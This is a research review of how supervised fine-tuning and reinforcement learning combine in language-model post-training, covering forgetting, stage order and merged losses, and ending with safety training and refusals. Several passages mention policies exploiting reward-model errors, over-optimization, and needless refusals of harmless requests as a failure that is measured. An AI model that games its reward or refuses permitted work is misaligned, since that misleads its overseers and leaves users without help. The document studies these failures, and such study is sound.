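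The number of different solutions still had a separate effect. Three passes through the 39,000 correct solutions took almost as much computation as one pass through the largest set, but produced a worse model. To find out what the extra solutions contributed, Hou and colleagues had a language model label the methods in them, such as modular arithmetic or proof by contradiction. Larger sets contained more of the rare methods. When the researchers left out solutions that used rare methods, the resulting model used those methods 455 times on MMLU-Pro instead of 550, and correct answers that used them fell from 108 to 40.

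If SFT needs varied solutions, RLHF could make a model a worse source of demonstrations. Hou and colleagues' verifiable reward gives every correct solution the same score, whatever its method, but a learned reward model scores some good answers higher than others. Kirk and colleagues' RLHF models wrote nearly the same summary each time, so sampling such a model eight times would add little to a dataset.

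The average scores also seem to reflect answer format as well as reasoning. Four of the 12 tests account for almost nine-tenths of the gain from RL. On one of them, MMLU-Pro, the base model scored 9.2 percent, the RL model scored 45.7 percent, and the SFT model trained on 15,607 of Qwen3 14B's solutions scored 1.1 percent. The questions have up to ten options, so random guessing would score about 10 percent. A score near 1 percent suggests that the SFT model did not give its answers in a form that could be scored. Much of the apparent improvement in generalization from RL may therefore come from a more reliable answer format, which a small amount of instruction tuning could also provide.

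### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Training on a new task can also damage a model's existing abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much SFT and RL do this. They trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, instruction following, common sense and programming. The RL reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare SFT and RL models that had learned the new task equally well.

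RL left the model's old abilities almost unchanged, while SFT improved the new ability but weakened the old ones. The loss was greatest when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a large decline in other abilities. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment shows what happens when a developer adds a specialized skill to a finished assistant.

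Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of training method. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. In a small image-recognition network, it explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the change in the network's weights explained 34 to 58 percent, depending on the measure. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71 percent. A developer can therefore use it to estimate forgetting without testing every old ability.

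They then compared four methods on the chemistry questions to test which feature of RL keeps this distance small. Unlike SFT, RL both trains on the model's own responses and lowers the probability of wrong ones.

| | Learns from correct responses only | Also learns from wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own responses | Imitating its own correct answers: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
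| Responses from elsewhere | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO, a relative of DPO: more forgetting |

Forgetting was reduced by training on the model's own responses rather than by learning from mistakes. SimPO's result suggests that preference fine-tuning without sampling may cause as much forgetting as SFT. SFT can also cause little forgetting if the demonstrations are close to what the model would write anyway. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model caused no more forgetting than RL. In the image network, the researchers could calculate the set of correct labels closest to the starting model, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL.

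A theorem in the paper explains the link. Let π₀ be the starting model and *q* the probability that it answers a prompt correctly. Among all policies that are always correct, the closest to π₀ keeps the correct answers in their original proportions and drops the wrong ones:

$$\pi^\dagger(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[y \text{ is correct}]}{q}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^\dagger \,\|\, \pi_0) = \log \frac{1}{q}$$

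Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the perfectly accurate policy closest to the starting model, among those the model can represent. Suppose the starting model gives correct answer A 30 percent of the time, correct answer B 10 percent, and wrong answers otherwise. RL produces a model that gives A 75 percent of the time and B 25 percent, at a distance of 0.92 from the starting model. SFT on demonstrations that all give B produces an equally accurate model at a distance of 2.30. RL's advantage has a limit, however. If the starting model is right only once in a hundred attempts, even the closest perfect policy is at a distance of 4.6.

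The theorem does not apply to learned reward models, which give different scores to different good answers. Without a KL penalty, the best policy would always give the highest-scoring answer, however rare it was at first. Kirk and colleagues' largest OPT model wrote nearly the same summary each time it was given the same post, so it must have moved far from the SFT model, which wrote varied ones. The KL penalty in RLHF usually keeps the policy near the SFT model, so it does not restore what the model forgot during SFT.

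Results from other kinds of reward are mixed. RL with a learned reward model damaged InstructGPT's reading comprehension until the researchers added pretraining text to the training. Wang and colleagues instead used RL that rewarded similarity to a demonstration, and it preserved general knowledge better than SFT did. Training on a model's own responses probably reduces forgetting with learned rewards too, but does not prevent it.

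### Reinforcement learning as repair

If SFT damages some abilities, part of RL's apparent benefit after SFT may come from undoing the damage. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) examined this using Chu and colleagues' card game and a verifiable reward. It measured success on the unfamiliar card values at several points during SFT, and again after RL.

| Model | Best point early in SFT | End of SFT | After RL |
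|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 17.52% | 8.97% | 15.38% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.67% | 17.09% | 19.66% |

During SFT, both models' performance on unfamiliar values peaked early and then fell, while their performance on familiar values kept improving. RL recovered about three-quarters of Llama's loss and nearly all of Qwen's, but slightly reduced performance on familiar values. Neither model exceeded its earlier peak on unfamiliar values. If SFT went on too long, RL could recover only part of the loss. Jin and colleagues conclude that RL mostly restores abilities that SFT has damaged and does not create new ones.

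This evidence comes from an early draft that tested two models on one game, and Qwen's loss was small to begin with. The conclusion also fits the card game better than Chu and colleagues' other task. In that task, RL raised success in unfamiliar cities from 16.7 percent to 77.8 percent, compared with a previous best of 44.0 percent, which is hard to explain as recovery of an ability lost during SFT.

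RL may not be the only way to repair the damage. Jin and colleagues compared the models' weight matrices before and after training. Each matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and training rotated the directions but hardly changed the amounts. Resetting the directions with the strongest stretching, or those in the first quarter of the model's layers, recovered 70 to 80 percent of performance on unfamiliar card values without RL.

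This kind of repair can make two methods look like complements. Suppose a base model scores 15 on an unfamiliar test, SFT lowers the score to 9, RL alone leaves it at 15, and SFT followed by RL also ends at 15. The interaction is 15 − 9 − 15 + 15 = +6, because RL adds six points after SFT and none without it. Yet the final score is no better than the base model's. SFT may still be worthwhile for its gains on familiar tasks, and its data and length affect what RL can achieve later. But for Llama, stopping SFT early gave a better result on unfamiliar card values than completing SFT and then repairing the model with RL.

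## Experiments on the order of the stages and on training with both at once

In Jin and colleagues' card game, RL could not repair the damage from too much SFT, so the SFT model with the highest score may be a poor starting point for RL. Several studies have tested this by varying the SFT stage, keeping the RL stage the same, and comparing the final models. Others reversed the order of the stages or trained on both signals at once. Most of these studies used verifiable rewards, so it is less certain that their results apply to learned reward models.

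### When a better SFT model leads to a worse final model

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models on mathematics, using more than a million GPU hours. They first fine-tuned the models on solutions written by stronger reasoning models, then trained them using GRPO with a verifiable reward. The researchers varied how many solutions they used, how they selected them and how many passes they made through them, and measured average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

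With Mistral NeMo 12B, accuracy after SFT kept rising through four passes over the same data, but accuracy after RL stopped improving beyond two. Similarly, selecting the shortest solutions for SFT raised accuracy faster than selecting solutions at random, but the models were clearly worse after RL. Kang and colleagues suggest that short solutions resemble what the model already writes, so they are easy to learn but prepare it poorly for RL. In one comparison with Llama 3 8B, the model trained with SFT on varied examples without repetition scored 5 points lower on a mathematics test than the model trained on repeated examples, but about 6 points higher once both had been through RL.

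For the same amount of computation, training twice on half of the examples usually gave better results than training once on all of them, both before and after RL.

The table shows how well three measurements of the SFT model predicted the ranking of the final models. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

| Measured after SFT | Llama 3 8B, different amounts and passes | Mistral NeMo 12B, different amounts and passes | Llama 3 8B, different selections | Mistral NeMo 12B, different selections |
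|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a single attempt | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Loss on held-out demonstrations | 0.94 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Success within 64 attempts | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Kang and colleagues found that models whose held-out loss had risen during SFT gained less from RL. Held-out loss cannot be used to rank models trained on different selections of data, because each selection needs its own held-out examples. Ouyang and colleagues found that held-out loss did not predict well how labelers rated InstructGPT's SFT models. The two results are compatible because Kang and colleagues used the loss to predict how much RL would improve a model, not how labelers would rate it before RL.

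Correlations of 0.69 to 0.78 are still high. A better SFT model usually led to a better final model, and the SFT score was misleading mainly when a model had trained for too long or on easy examples. Each correlation comes from only 10 to 17 SFT models.

The Llama and Mistral models had already been instruction-tuned, so these results concern extra SFT on reasoning, not the SFT that first turns a base model into an assistant. Kang and colleagues also tested a base model, Qwen3 4B. Every SFT dataset raised its accuracy, but most led to lower accuracy after RL than RL alone. The exceptions were datasets that included the longest solutions, which improved the final result. For the other datasets, adding RL changed the effect of SFT from positive to negative, so the interaction is negative on any scale, and the two methods interfere.

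### Why success within many attempts matters

With a right-or-wrong reward, GRPO learns only from prompts where some attempts succeed and others fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and there are *G* attempts, the probability of such a mixed group is

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

Suppose two SFT models both average 50 percent accuracy on a single attempt. One always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The other has a 50 percent chance of solving any problem on each attempt. With eight attempts per problem, the first model never produces a group with both right and wrong answers, while the second does so 99 percent of the time. Within 64 attempts, the first still solves half of the problems and the second solves practically all of them.

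Measuring success within many attempts also counts rare solutions. If a model solves a problem in 4 of 256 attempts, its accuracy on that problem is 1.6 percent, but a random 64 of those attempts have a 69 percent chance of including a correct one. RL can build on such rare successes. SFT therefore helps RL when it enables the model to sample correct answers to more problems, and hurts when it narrows the model's answers so much that some correct ones almost never appear. In the extreme case, Qu's digit-string experiments, the model never sampled a complete solution and RL achieved nothing.

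If this is right, varied demonstrations should prepare a model for RL better than similar ones. Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) tested this in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*. They took pools of correct solutions and described each solution by the kinds and order of its reasoning steps. From one pool they then selected two datasets of equal size, one with widely differing solutions and one with similar solutions. They trained OLMo 3 7B separately on each dataset, then applied the same RL on puzzles with rule-based checks.

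The model trained on diverse solutions had a solve rate within eight attempts that was 16.9 percentage points higher than the other model's on types of puzzle that SFT had not covered. Across the whole test, it solved 1,133 questions that the other model missed and missed 53 that the other model solved. These figures come from a single training run for each model.

Using more teachers is another way to get varied solutions. In one comparison, Qwen3 4B was trained on puzzle solutions from either one teacher or twelve, with the number of solutions fixed, and then went through RL on mathematics. Accuracy on a standard mathematics test was 34 percent with one teacher and 65 percent with twelve. Better teachers among the twelve may explain some of this gain, but not all of it, because selecting diverse solutions also helped when one model had written them all. In that case, the share of problems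 solved within eight attempts rose by 3.4 to 6.2 points across ten mathematics benchmarks.

Zhang, Wu and Li also looked for the mechanism directly. Before RL, the model trained on diverse solutions had slightly lower average accuracy than the other model but produced mixed groups on more prompts, 54.7 percent (35 prompts) compared with 46.9 percent (30 prompts). This is consistent with the formula, but they tested only 64 prompts, so the difference is just five prompts.

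The formula does not apply to a learned reward model, which usually gives different scores even to two poor answers. Variety should still help in RLHF, because training cannot reinforce an excellent answer that the policy never samples.

### Weighting demonstrations for the RL that follows

A developer can also change the SFT loss without changing the data. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, compared many SFT losses on logic puzzles with a verifiable reward and found that the ranking of the models often changed after RL. For Qwen3 1.7B, a loss that ignored tokens to which the model assigned low probability produced the best model after SFT but the worst after RL.

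They attribute such reversals to a mismatch between the model that wrote the demonstrations and the model that learns from them. A strong teacher may begin a solution with a step that works only if followed by a difficult continuation. SFT teaches the student to take that step, but during RL the student takes it, continues in its own way, and fails.

Their remedy, called PEAR, multiplies the SFT loss on each token by a weight that depends on the rest of the demonstration:

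$$G_t = \gamma^{\,T-t} \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}$$

Here *T* is the length of the demonstration and γ is a discount of 0.999. A token's weight is small when the student is much less likely than the teacher to continue as the demonstration does. Zhang, Xu and colleagues limit each ratio to between 0.92 and 1.35 to keep the product from becoming extreme, but a hundred unlikely tokens can still reduce the weight of an earlier one to about 0.0003.

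The table gives success rates on a set of puzzles used for RL, after SFT on a different set.

| Qwen3 base model | RL only | Ordinary SFT, then RL | Weighted SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.8 | 8.4 | 13.1 |
| 1.7B | 2.8 | 13.1 | 38.3 |
| 4B | 8.0 | 49.5 | 59.8 |
| 8B | 15.0 | 53.3 | 61.7 |

SFT raised the final score at every size, and the choice of SFT loss also affected it. Without scores for SFT alone, we can't tell from the table whether the methods were complements. The weighting made less difference on mathematics, where it raised the average after RL from 39 to 43 percent for the 4B model and from 35 to 41 percent for the 8B model.

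A simpler version weighted each token only by its own ratio, ignoring later tokens. On mathematics, it did worse than ordinary SFT for three of the four model sizes. This supports the explanation, because it suggests that the results depend on whether the student can follow the rest of the solution.

In the test closest to ordinary instruction tuning, which used Qwen3 0.6B and IFEval, weighting raised the final score from 37 to 58 percent. Zhang, Xu and colleagues leave learned reward models to future work, but the same mismatch could arise in RLHF because the policy there also has to continue from its own text.

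### Demonstrations with wrong answers

If SFT mainly makes useful responses likely enough for RL to reinforce, its demonstrations may not need to be correct. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested this with the base model OLMo 2 1B and GSM8K school mathematics problems. They inserted realistic mistakes, such as multiplying instead of dividing, into the worked solutions and carried each mistake through to the final answer. In other versions they corrupted only the reasoning or only the answer. They made 361 versions of the training data in total and ran SFT on each, then GRPO on the uncorrupted problems with a verifiable reward.

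They also wrote tiny datasets of three-line examples that showed only the format of a solution. Some contained false arithmetic, including one that gave the sum of 655 and 115 as 26. The table shows the share of test problems that the model solved within two attempts.

| Training | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| No SFT | – | 35.00 |
| SFT on correct solutions | 43.61 | 60.71 |
| SFT on entirely corrupted data (average) | 13.80 | about 60 |
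| SFT on eight short examples with false arithmetic | – | 69.30 |

Corrupted solutions severely damaged the SFT model, but RL repaired the damage almost completely. Even the worst corrupted data lowered the score after RL by only 1.83 points. The correlation between scores before and after RL was close to zero, whereas Kang and colleagues found a fairly strong one. The two studies do not contradict each other, because the scores after RL varied so little here that there was almost no variation for the earlier scores to predict.

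Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT taught the form of a solution and RL taught the reasoning. SFT helped partly because the scoring accepted answers only in an exact format. The model trained with RL alone formatted its solutions poorly but solved 80.1 percent of the problems within 32 attempts, so its main weakness was reliability.

The base model solved 21.99 percent of the problems in one attempt, so it must solve at least that share within two attempts. With correct demonstrations, the interaction is then at least 60.71 − 43.61 − 35.00 + 21.99 = +4.09 points, so SFT and RL were complements here when measured in percentage points. In log-odds, the interaction is at least +0.04, which is close to additive.

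The advantage of false arithmetic over correct solutions is harder to interpret. Eight short examples with correct arithmetic led to a final score of 60.93, more than 8 points below the score with eight false ones. False sums are unlikely to teach more than true ones, so chance may explain much of that difference. But nearly all of the short datasets led to better final models than any of the 361 versions with full solutions, so long SFT on detailed solutions probably restricted what RL could find.

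Wrong demonstrations would do more harm in RLHF than in RL with a rule that checks the final answer. The rule scores a given answer the same way whatever the SFT model has learned. In RLHF, the SFT model also writes the responses that people compare, and if nearly all of them are wrong, the reward model learns little from the comparisons about what a right answer looks like.

### RL first and SFT second

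*SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested both orders of SFT and RL on Qwen2.5-Math 7B. SFT used solutions by DeepSeek R1, and RL used a verifiable reward. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| SFT only | 47.3 |
| RL only | 49.4 |
| SFT, then RL | 52.5 |
| RL, then SFT | 37.4 |

SFT after RL removed 12 of the 15 points that RL had gained. Adding a KL penalty to the SFT stage raised the result only to 38.3. Niu and colleagues (on grammar) and Wang, Cheng and colleagues (on chat) also saw SFT undo earlier training. In this experiment, however, the final model was even worse than one trained with SFT alone on the same demonstrations.

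Moving towards the demonstrations cannot explain that, because SFT alone also moved the model towards them and reached 47.3. Fu and colleagues suggest that RL reduced the model's capacity to learn. After RL, the model's entropy was very low, meaning that it gave nearly all the probability to a few tokens. Entropy rose sharply when SFT began and stopped falling after about 90 steps. A different learning rate or a longer SFT stage might have changed the outcome. The standard order worked better, but its interaction was still 52.5 − 47.3 − 49.4 + 34.0 = −10.2, so the two methods were substitutes when measured in percentage points.

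### When the combination is no better than one method

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*, tried several ways of combining SFT and RL in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which processes both images and text. SFT taught the model to write long step-by-step solutions. The RL reward was 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for the right format. The model had already been instruction-tuned, so "None" in the table means no further training.

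| Training | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 50.3 |
| SFT only | 51.4 |
| RL only | 55.1 |
| SFT, then RL | 51.4 |
| RL, with SFT on the questions that the model always failed | 53.6 |
| RL with parts of solutions as hints, gradually removed | 54.9 |
| SFT on the RL model's correct answers, with long solutions for the questions it failed | 54.0 |
| Averaging the weights of the SFT and RL models | 54.3 |

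RL added 4.8 points to the original model's score and nothing to the SFT model's, so the interaction for the usual sequence of SFT then RL is −4.8. None of the other combinations beat RL alone on average either.

The methods had different strengths. RL improved accuracy at every level of difficulty. SFT helped most on the hardest questions, where it could do better than RL, but made the model worse on the easiest ones. SFT also made the model's answers more than ten times as long. On one benchmark the SFT model wrote "wait" 249,091 times, while the original model and the RL model never used it. When RL started from the SFT model, a limit of 4,000 tokens cut off many answers and training collapsed. Chen, Yu and colleagues raised the limit to 16,000, but RL still brought no gain, and shortening SFT to a single pass did not help.

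The comparison may be biased toward RL alone. The researchers chose the RL settings by testing them on the original model, then reused them after SFT, changing only the length limit. They also trained an SFT model on 1,000 text-only solutions by DeepSeek R1 that scored 52.5, while the SFT model in the table, trained on 34,000 solutions to image questions, scored 51.4. They used the larger set so that SFT and RL would learn from the same questions, and did not try RL on the higher-scoring model. The results show that this SFT stage was a poor preparation for RL, but another one might have worked better.

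Document parsing, in which a model converts PDF pages into structured text, has produced conflicting results. In *Dissecting Post-Training*, SFT made almost no difference when a model wrote the text directly in Markdown, a simple markup format, while RL brought large gains. SFT was especially weak on complex tables and formulas. The reward measured the accuracy of the whole output, not preferences. The study's explanation is that SFT learns the predictable structure of a document, such as a table's layout, but struggles with the contents of the cells. The SFT loss gives each token the same weight, so when the model is equally unsure of a digit and a separator, getting the digit wrong is penalized no more heavily.

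*Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) reports nearly the opposite pattern. SFT brought large gains in document parsing, and RL then raised the smaller model's score on one parsing benchmark only from 85.5 to 86.0. RL did more to repair general image understanding, raising the model's score on one test from 75.7 after SFT to 77.9. So SFT is not always weak at document parsing. The base model, the training data and the output format probably affect how much each method adds.

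### One loss for both signals

When a developer runs the stages in sequence, RL no longer uses the demonstrations. Fu and colleagues designed supervised reinforcement fine-tuning (SRFT) to use demonstrations and RL throughout training. For a question *x* with demonstration *y*\*, and apart from averaging, its loss is

$$L = -\,w_{\text{SFT}} \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) \;-\; A^* \sum_t \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}) \;-\; w_{\text{RL}} \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \;+\; \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)$$

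where *y*⁺ and *y*⁻ are correct and incorrect answers sampled from the model itself.

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss with a weight of 0.5e^(−H), where H is the policy's entropy. When the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens, entropy is high and the demonstration has less influence. The weighting is meant to prevent the large, disruptive changes that SFT can cause when the demonstrations differ greatly from the model's own outputs.

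The second term treats the demonstration as if it were one of the model's own attempts in GRPO. A\* is the demonstration's advantage, which is the amount by which its reward exceeds the group average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the model makes eight attempts and all of them fail, ordinary GRPO gives no training signal, but a correct demonstration added to the group has an advantage of 2.83. If seven of the eight attempts succeed, the demonstration's advantage is only 0.35, and if all of them succeed it is zero. The term therefore has the most effect on questions that the model cannot yet answer.

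This second term contains probabilities rather than their logarithms, so its gradient gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Wu and colleagues' dynamic fine-tuning weights tokens in the same way. SRFT in effect adds a version of dynamic fine-tuning in which the demonstration has more influence on harder questions.

The last two terms are RL with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. The weight on the model's own correct answers is 0.1e^H, so it shrinks as the entropy H falls, which keeps the model from settling too soon on a few answers. At an entropy of 0.2, the weight is 0.41 on the demonstration and 0.12 on the model's correct answers. At an entropy of 1, the weights are 0.18 and 0.27.

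In the main experiment, again on mathematics, SFT alone scored 54.3, RL alone 49.3, and SFT followed by RL 54.5. SRFT, which merges the two losses, scored 59.1, 4.6 points more than SFT followed by RL. On tests outside mathematics, SRFT averaged 62.5, compared with 54.6 for SFT followed by RL.

Much of this advantage depended on how the two training signals were weighted; training on both at once was not enough. When Fu and colleagues fixed the SFT weight at 1, the score fell to 55.1, only 0.6 points above SFT followed by RL. Fixing the weight on the model's own correct answers gave a score of 56.2.

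### Choosing SFT updates that raise the reward

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Two-Stage Training*, found that adding the two objectives with equal weights produced a lower reward than RL alone in their first test, on mathematics with a verifiable reward. But Fu and colleagues had found in a preliminary experiment that a plain sum did better than RL alone. The studies used different models and settings, so a plain sum evidently works only in some cases.

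Chen, Han and colleagues propose a method called BRIDGE, which learns which SFT updates help RL. It splits the parameters into two groups. The main group, θ, contains the model's ordinary weights. The other, *w*, is a small set of added weights called an adapter. The ideal version of the method solves one problem inside another:

$$\max_w \; J_{\text{SFT}}(\theta^*(w), w) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(w) = \arg\max_\theta J_{\text{RL}}(\theta, w)$$

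For any choice of adapter, the inner problem finds the model that maximizes the RL objective, J_RL. The outer problem finds the adapter for which that model maximizes J_SFT, the log-probability of the demonstrations. Solving this exactly would require completing RL for every adapter considered, so Chen, Han and colleagues approximate the solution by alternating between two updates.

The first update moves the main weights towards a mixture of both objectives, (1 − λ)J_SFT + λJ_RL. At the same time, a copy of the main weights, θ̂, takes a step with RL only. The second update changes the adapter to increase

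$$(1-\lambda)\, J_{\text{SFT}}(\theta, w) + \lambda\,\big[\,J_{\text{RL}}(\theta, w) - J_{\text{RL}}(\hat\theta, w)\,\big]$$

The researchers call the difference in brackets the cooperative gain. It measures how much better the model trained on both signals does on the RL objective than the copy trained with RL only. The adapter thus learns to steer SFT towards updates that also raise the reward. After training, the developer merges the adapter into the model, so it adds no computation when the model is used.

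On five mathematics benchmarks, BRIDGE reached average accuracies of 36.0 percent with Qwen2.5 3B, 24.7 percent with Llama 3.2 3B and 49.9 percent with Qwen3 8B. It consistently outperformed SFT followed by RL and other merged methods, by more than three points on average, and took less time than the two-stage sequence. It still performed fairly well when the researchers added noise to the rewards. This is relevant to RLHF because learned rewards also contain errors, though these are often systematic, and a policy can learn to exploit them.

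### Complements, or a better way to combine substitutes?

Cooperative gain compares training on both signals with training on RL alone, so it measures what SFT adds to RL. A positive gain does not show that SFT and RL are complements, because their interaction is this gain minus what SFT adds to the base model.

In Fu and colleagues' main experiment, the base model scored 23.5, so the interaction for SFT followed by RL is 54.5 − 54.3 − 49.3 + 23.5 = −25.6. Using SRFT's score instead of 54.5 gives −21.0. For the methods to be complements, SRFT would have had to score above 80 percent, or above 79 percent if the interaction is measured in log-odds. The same base model scored 34.0 in the test of the two orders, so the exact size of the interaction is uncertain. Even so, it is clear that merging the methods worked better than using them in sequence and that they remained substitutes.

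If merging mainly repairs a poor sequence, a better SFT stage should bring similar gains. PEAR provides some evidence for this. It kept the two stages separate and improved final results on mathematics by 4 to 6 points for the larger Qwen3 models, about as much as the merged methods gained over their own baselines. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also made one direct comparison with a merged method, CHORD. Qwen3 0.6B solved 12.5 percent of logic puzzles when trained with PEAR and 11.4 percent when trained with CHORD. However, the difference is small, and CHORD was not designed to start from a base model.

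SFT and RL can be complements where SFT is closer to a precondition for RL, as in Misra and colleagues' experiments, though a few short examples were enough there. A merged loss can help more when training keeps including problems that the model cannot solve by itself, because the demonstrations continue to provide solutions that the model would not find by sampling.

### Joint training on demonstrations and preferences

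Fernando and colleagues (2024) argue that a model gradually forgets what it learned in SFT during DPO or RLHF. They prove that running the stages in sequence can be suboptimal for keeping both the SFT and preference losses low. They instead switch between the two losses throughout training, either at random or according to which is further from its best value.

A simplified example shows why order matters. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, the SFT loss is θ² and the preference loss is (θ − 1)². SFT moves θ to 0. Preference training then moves it to 1, as it would from any starting point, and there the preference loss is 0 but the SFT loss is 1. Training on the sum of the two losses ends at θ = 0.5, where each loss is 0.25 and the total is 0.5 instead of 1.

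In this example, stopping the second stage halfway would give exactly the same result as joint training. A KL penalty that keeps the policy near the SFT model has a similar effect. The argument is therefore strongest against a long second stage that does little to keep the policy near the SFT model. It also shares a limitation with Niu and colleagues' theorem, which is that a higher loss on the demonstrations does not prove that an assistant has become worse.

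In InstructGPT, which used a learned reward model, mixing a likelihood loss on pretraining text into the RL stage restored the reading comprehension that RL alone had damaged. The mixture worked as joint training is supposed to, although the extra text was not a set of demonstrations.

Switching between the losses every few steps also differs from alternating long stages. When Wang, Cheng and colleagues alternated whole rounds of SFT and DPO, each new round of SFT lowered the win rate. Joint training does not remove the need for a separate SFT stage, since Gorbatovski and colleagues found that one-stage preference methods did better with explicit SFT first.

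### An SFT loss as a guard against over-optimization

An SFT loss can also protect against errors in the reward model. Preference data covers only some of the possible responses, so many reward models fit it about equally well but may give very different scores to responses unlike those in the data. If the fitted reward model scores such a response too highly, RL will make the policy produce it more often. Stiennon and colleagues saw this problem, called over-optimization, when summaries got worse as their rewards increased.

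Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from a cautious policy, one that does as well as possible under the least favorable reward model that still fits the data. Let L(r) be the reward model's loss on the preference data and μ some baseline source of responses, such as the preferred responses in the data. The problem is

$$\max_\pi \min_r \; L(r) + \eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[r]\big)$$

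The minimum is over reward models, and η sets the weight of the policy's advantage over the baseline relative to fit to the data. A response that the data barely covers can receive a low score without making the fit worse, so the objective gives the policy no incentive to favor it.

Under suitable conditions, one can exchange the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed reward, the best policy then satisfies the equation behind DPO, *r* = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z. Its average reward minus the KL penalty is β log Z. The baseline's average reward also contains β log Z, so this awkward quantity cancels, just as it does in DPO. What remains, apart from a constant, is

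$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \eta\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The second term is an SFT loss on the baseline's responses. Adding it to DPO is therefore equivalent to training against the least favorable plausible reward model. The resulting policy provably comes close to any policy whose responses the preference data covers well, so the data doesn't have to cover every possible response.

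The same SFT term counters a known weakness of DPO, whose loss depends only on the difference between two responses. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 20 percent, the rejected one 10 percent and everything else 70 percent. DPO can lower its loss by reducing the first to 10 percent and the second to 1 percent. The model then separates the pair better, but it writes the preferred response half as often, and 89 percent of its responses are ones the comparison did not cover. This change would raise the SFT term on the preferred response from 1.6 to 2.3, so adding the term to the loss discourages it.

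The argument applies directly to learned reward models, unlike most of the experiments on merged training. Under this argument, SFT could complement preference training by letting a developer optimize further against preferences before the policy starts to exploit errors in the reward model. But the proof does not compare the four models needed to measure an interaction. When the SFT term uses the preferred responses from the same pairs, it adds no new demonstrations, so any gain comes from making preference training safer.

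## Safety and honesty tests of each stage

Most experiments on the order of the stages used mathematics or puzzles, where a rule can check the answer. No simple rule can determine whether a refusal was justified, or whether an assistant should have admitted that it didn't know. Developers usually have a model judge such responses, so the evidence on safety and honesty is closer to reward-model RL than most recent work on reasoning is. The two methods may also play different roles here, with demonstrations showing a model what its developer wants and rewards making it act that way more reliably.

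### Refusing harmful requests

An assistant can fail by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. A model that refuses every request never helps with a harmful one, so a safety test has to measure both failures.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the safety training of the company's o-series models, which reason in writing before they answer. OpenAI first trained a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gave the model safety-related prompts with the relevant part of its written safety policy, and recorded the reasoning and answers. A reward model with access to the policy filtered out poor examples. OpenAI removed the policy from the remaining prompts before SFT, so the model had to learn to recall the rules and reason about them unaided. OpenAI then applied RL, using the same reward model to score responses.

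In RLHF and RLAIF, a safety policy affects training only through the labels, and the model has to infer the rules from many examples. Here, SFT teaches the model the rules directly. In one example, a user writes in a simple letter-substitution code to ask for an untraceable way to take payments on a pornographic website. The o1 model decodes the request, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses.

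The full paper, by Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, compares four versions of the model, trained with safety data in neither stage, in SFT only, in RL only, or in both. The version with safety data in both stages did much better on harmful requests than the version with none, and the two with safety data in one stage fell in between. The versions did not rank in the same order on needless refusals, since a model that learns to refuse more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones.

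Intermediate scores show that each stage contributes, but they are consistent with the stages being either substitutes or complements. The design also limits what we can conclude about SFT and RL in general. All four versions start from a model that already follows instructions, so the comparison shows at which stage safety data helps most, but not whether a model can do without one of the stages. The same reward model filters the demonstrations and supplies the reward, so even the SFT-only version benefits from it, and the effects of the two stages are likely to overlap somewhat. However, a model is unlikely to discover the wording of a company's policy by trial and error, so RL cannot easily replace SFT for teaching that wording.

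OpenAI later changed both stages. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that training a model either to comply or to refuse works badly for requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. OpenAI's o3, trained that way, refused a question about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when it sounded malicious, but gave full details when the same question sounded technical.

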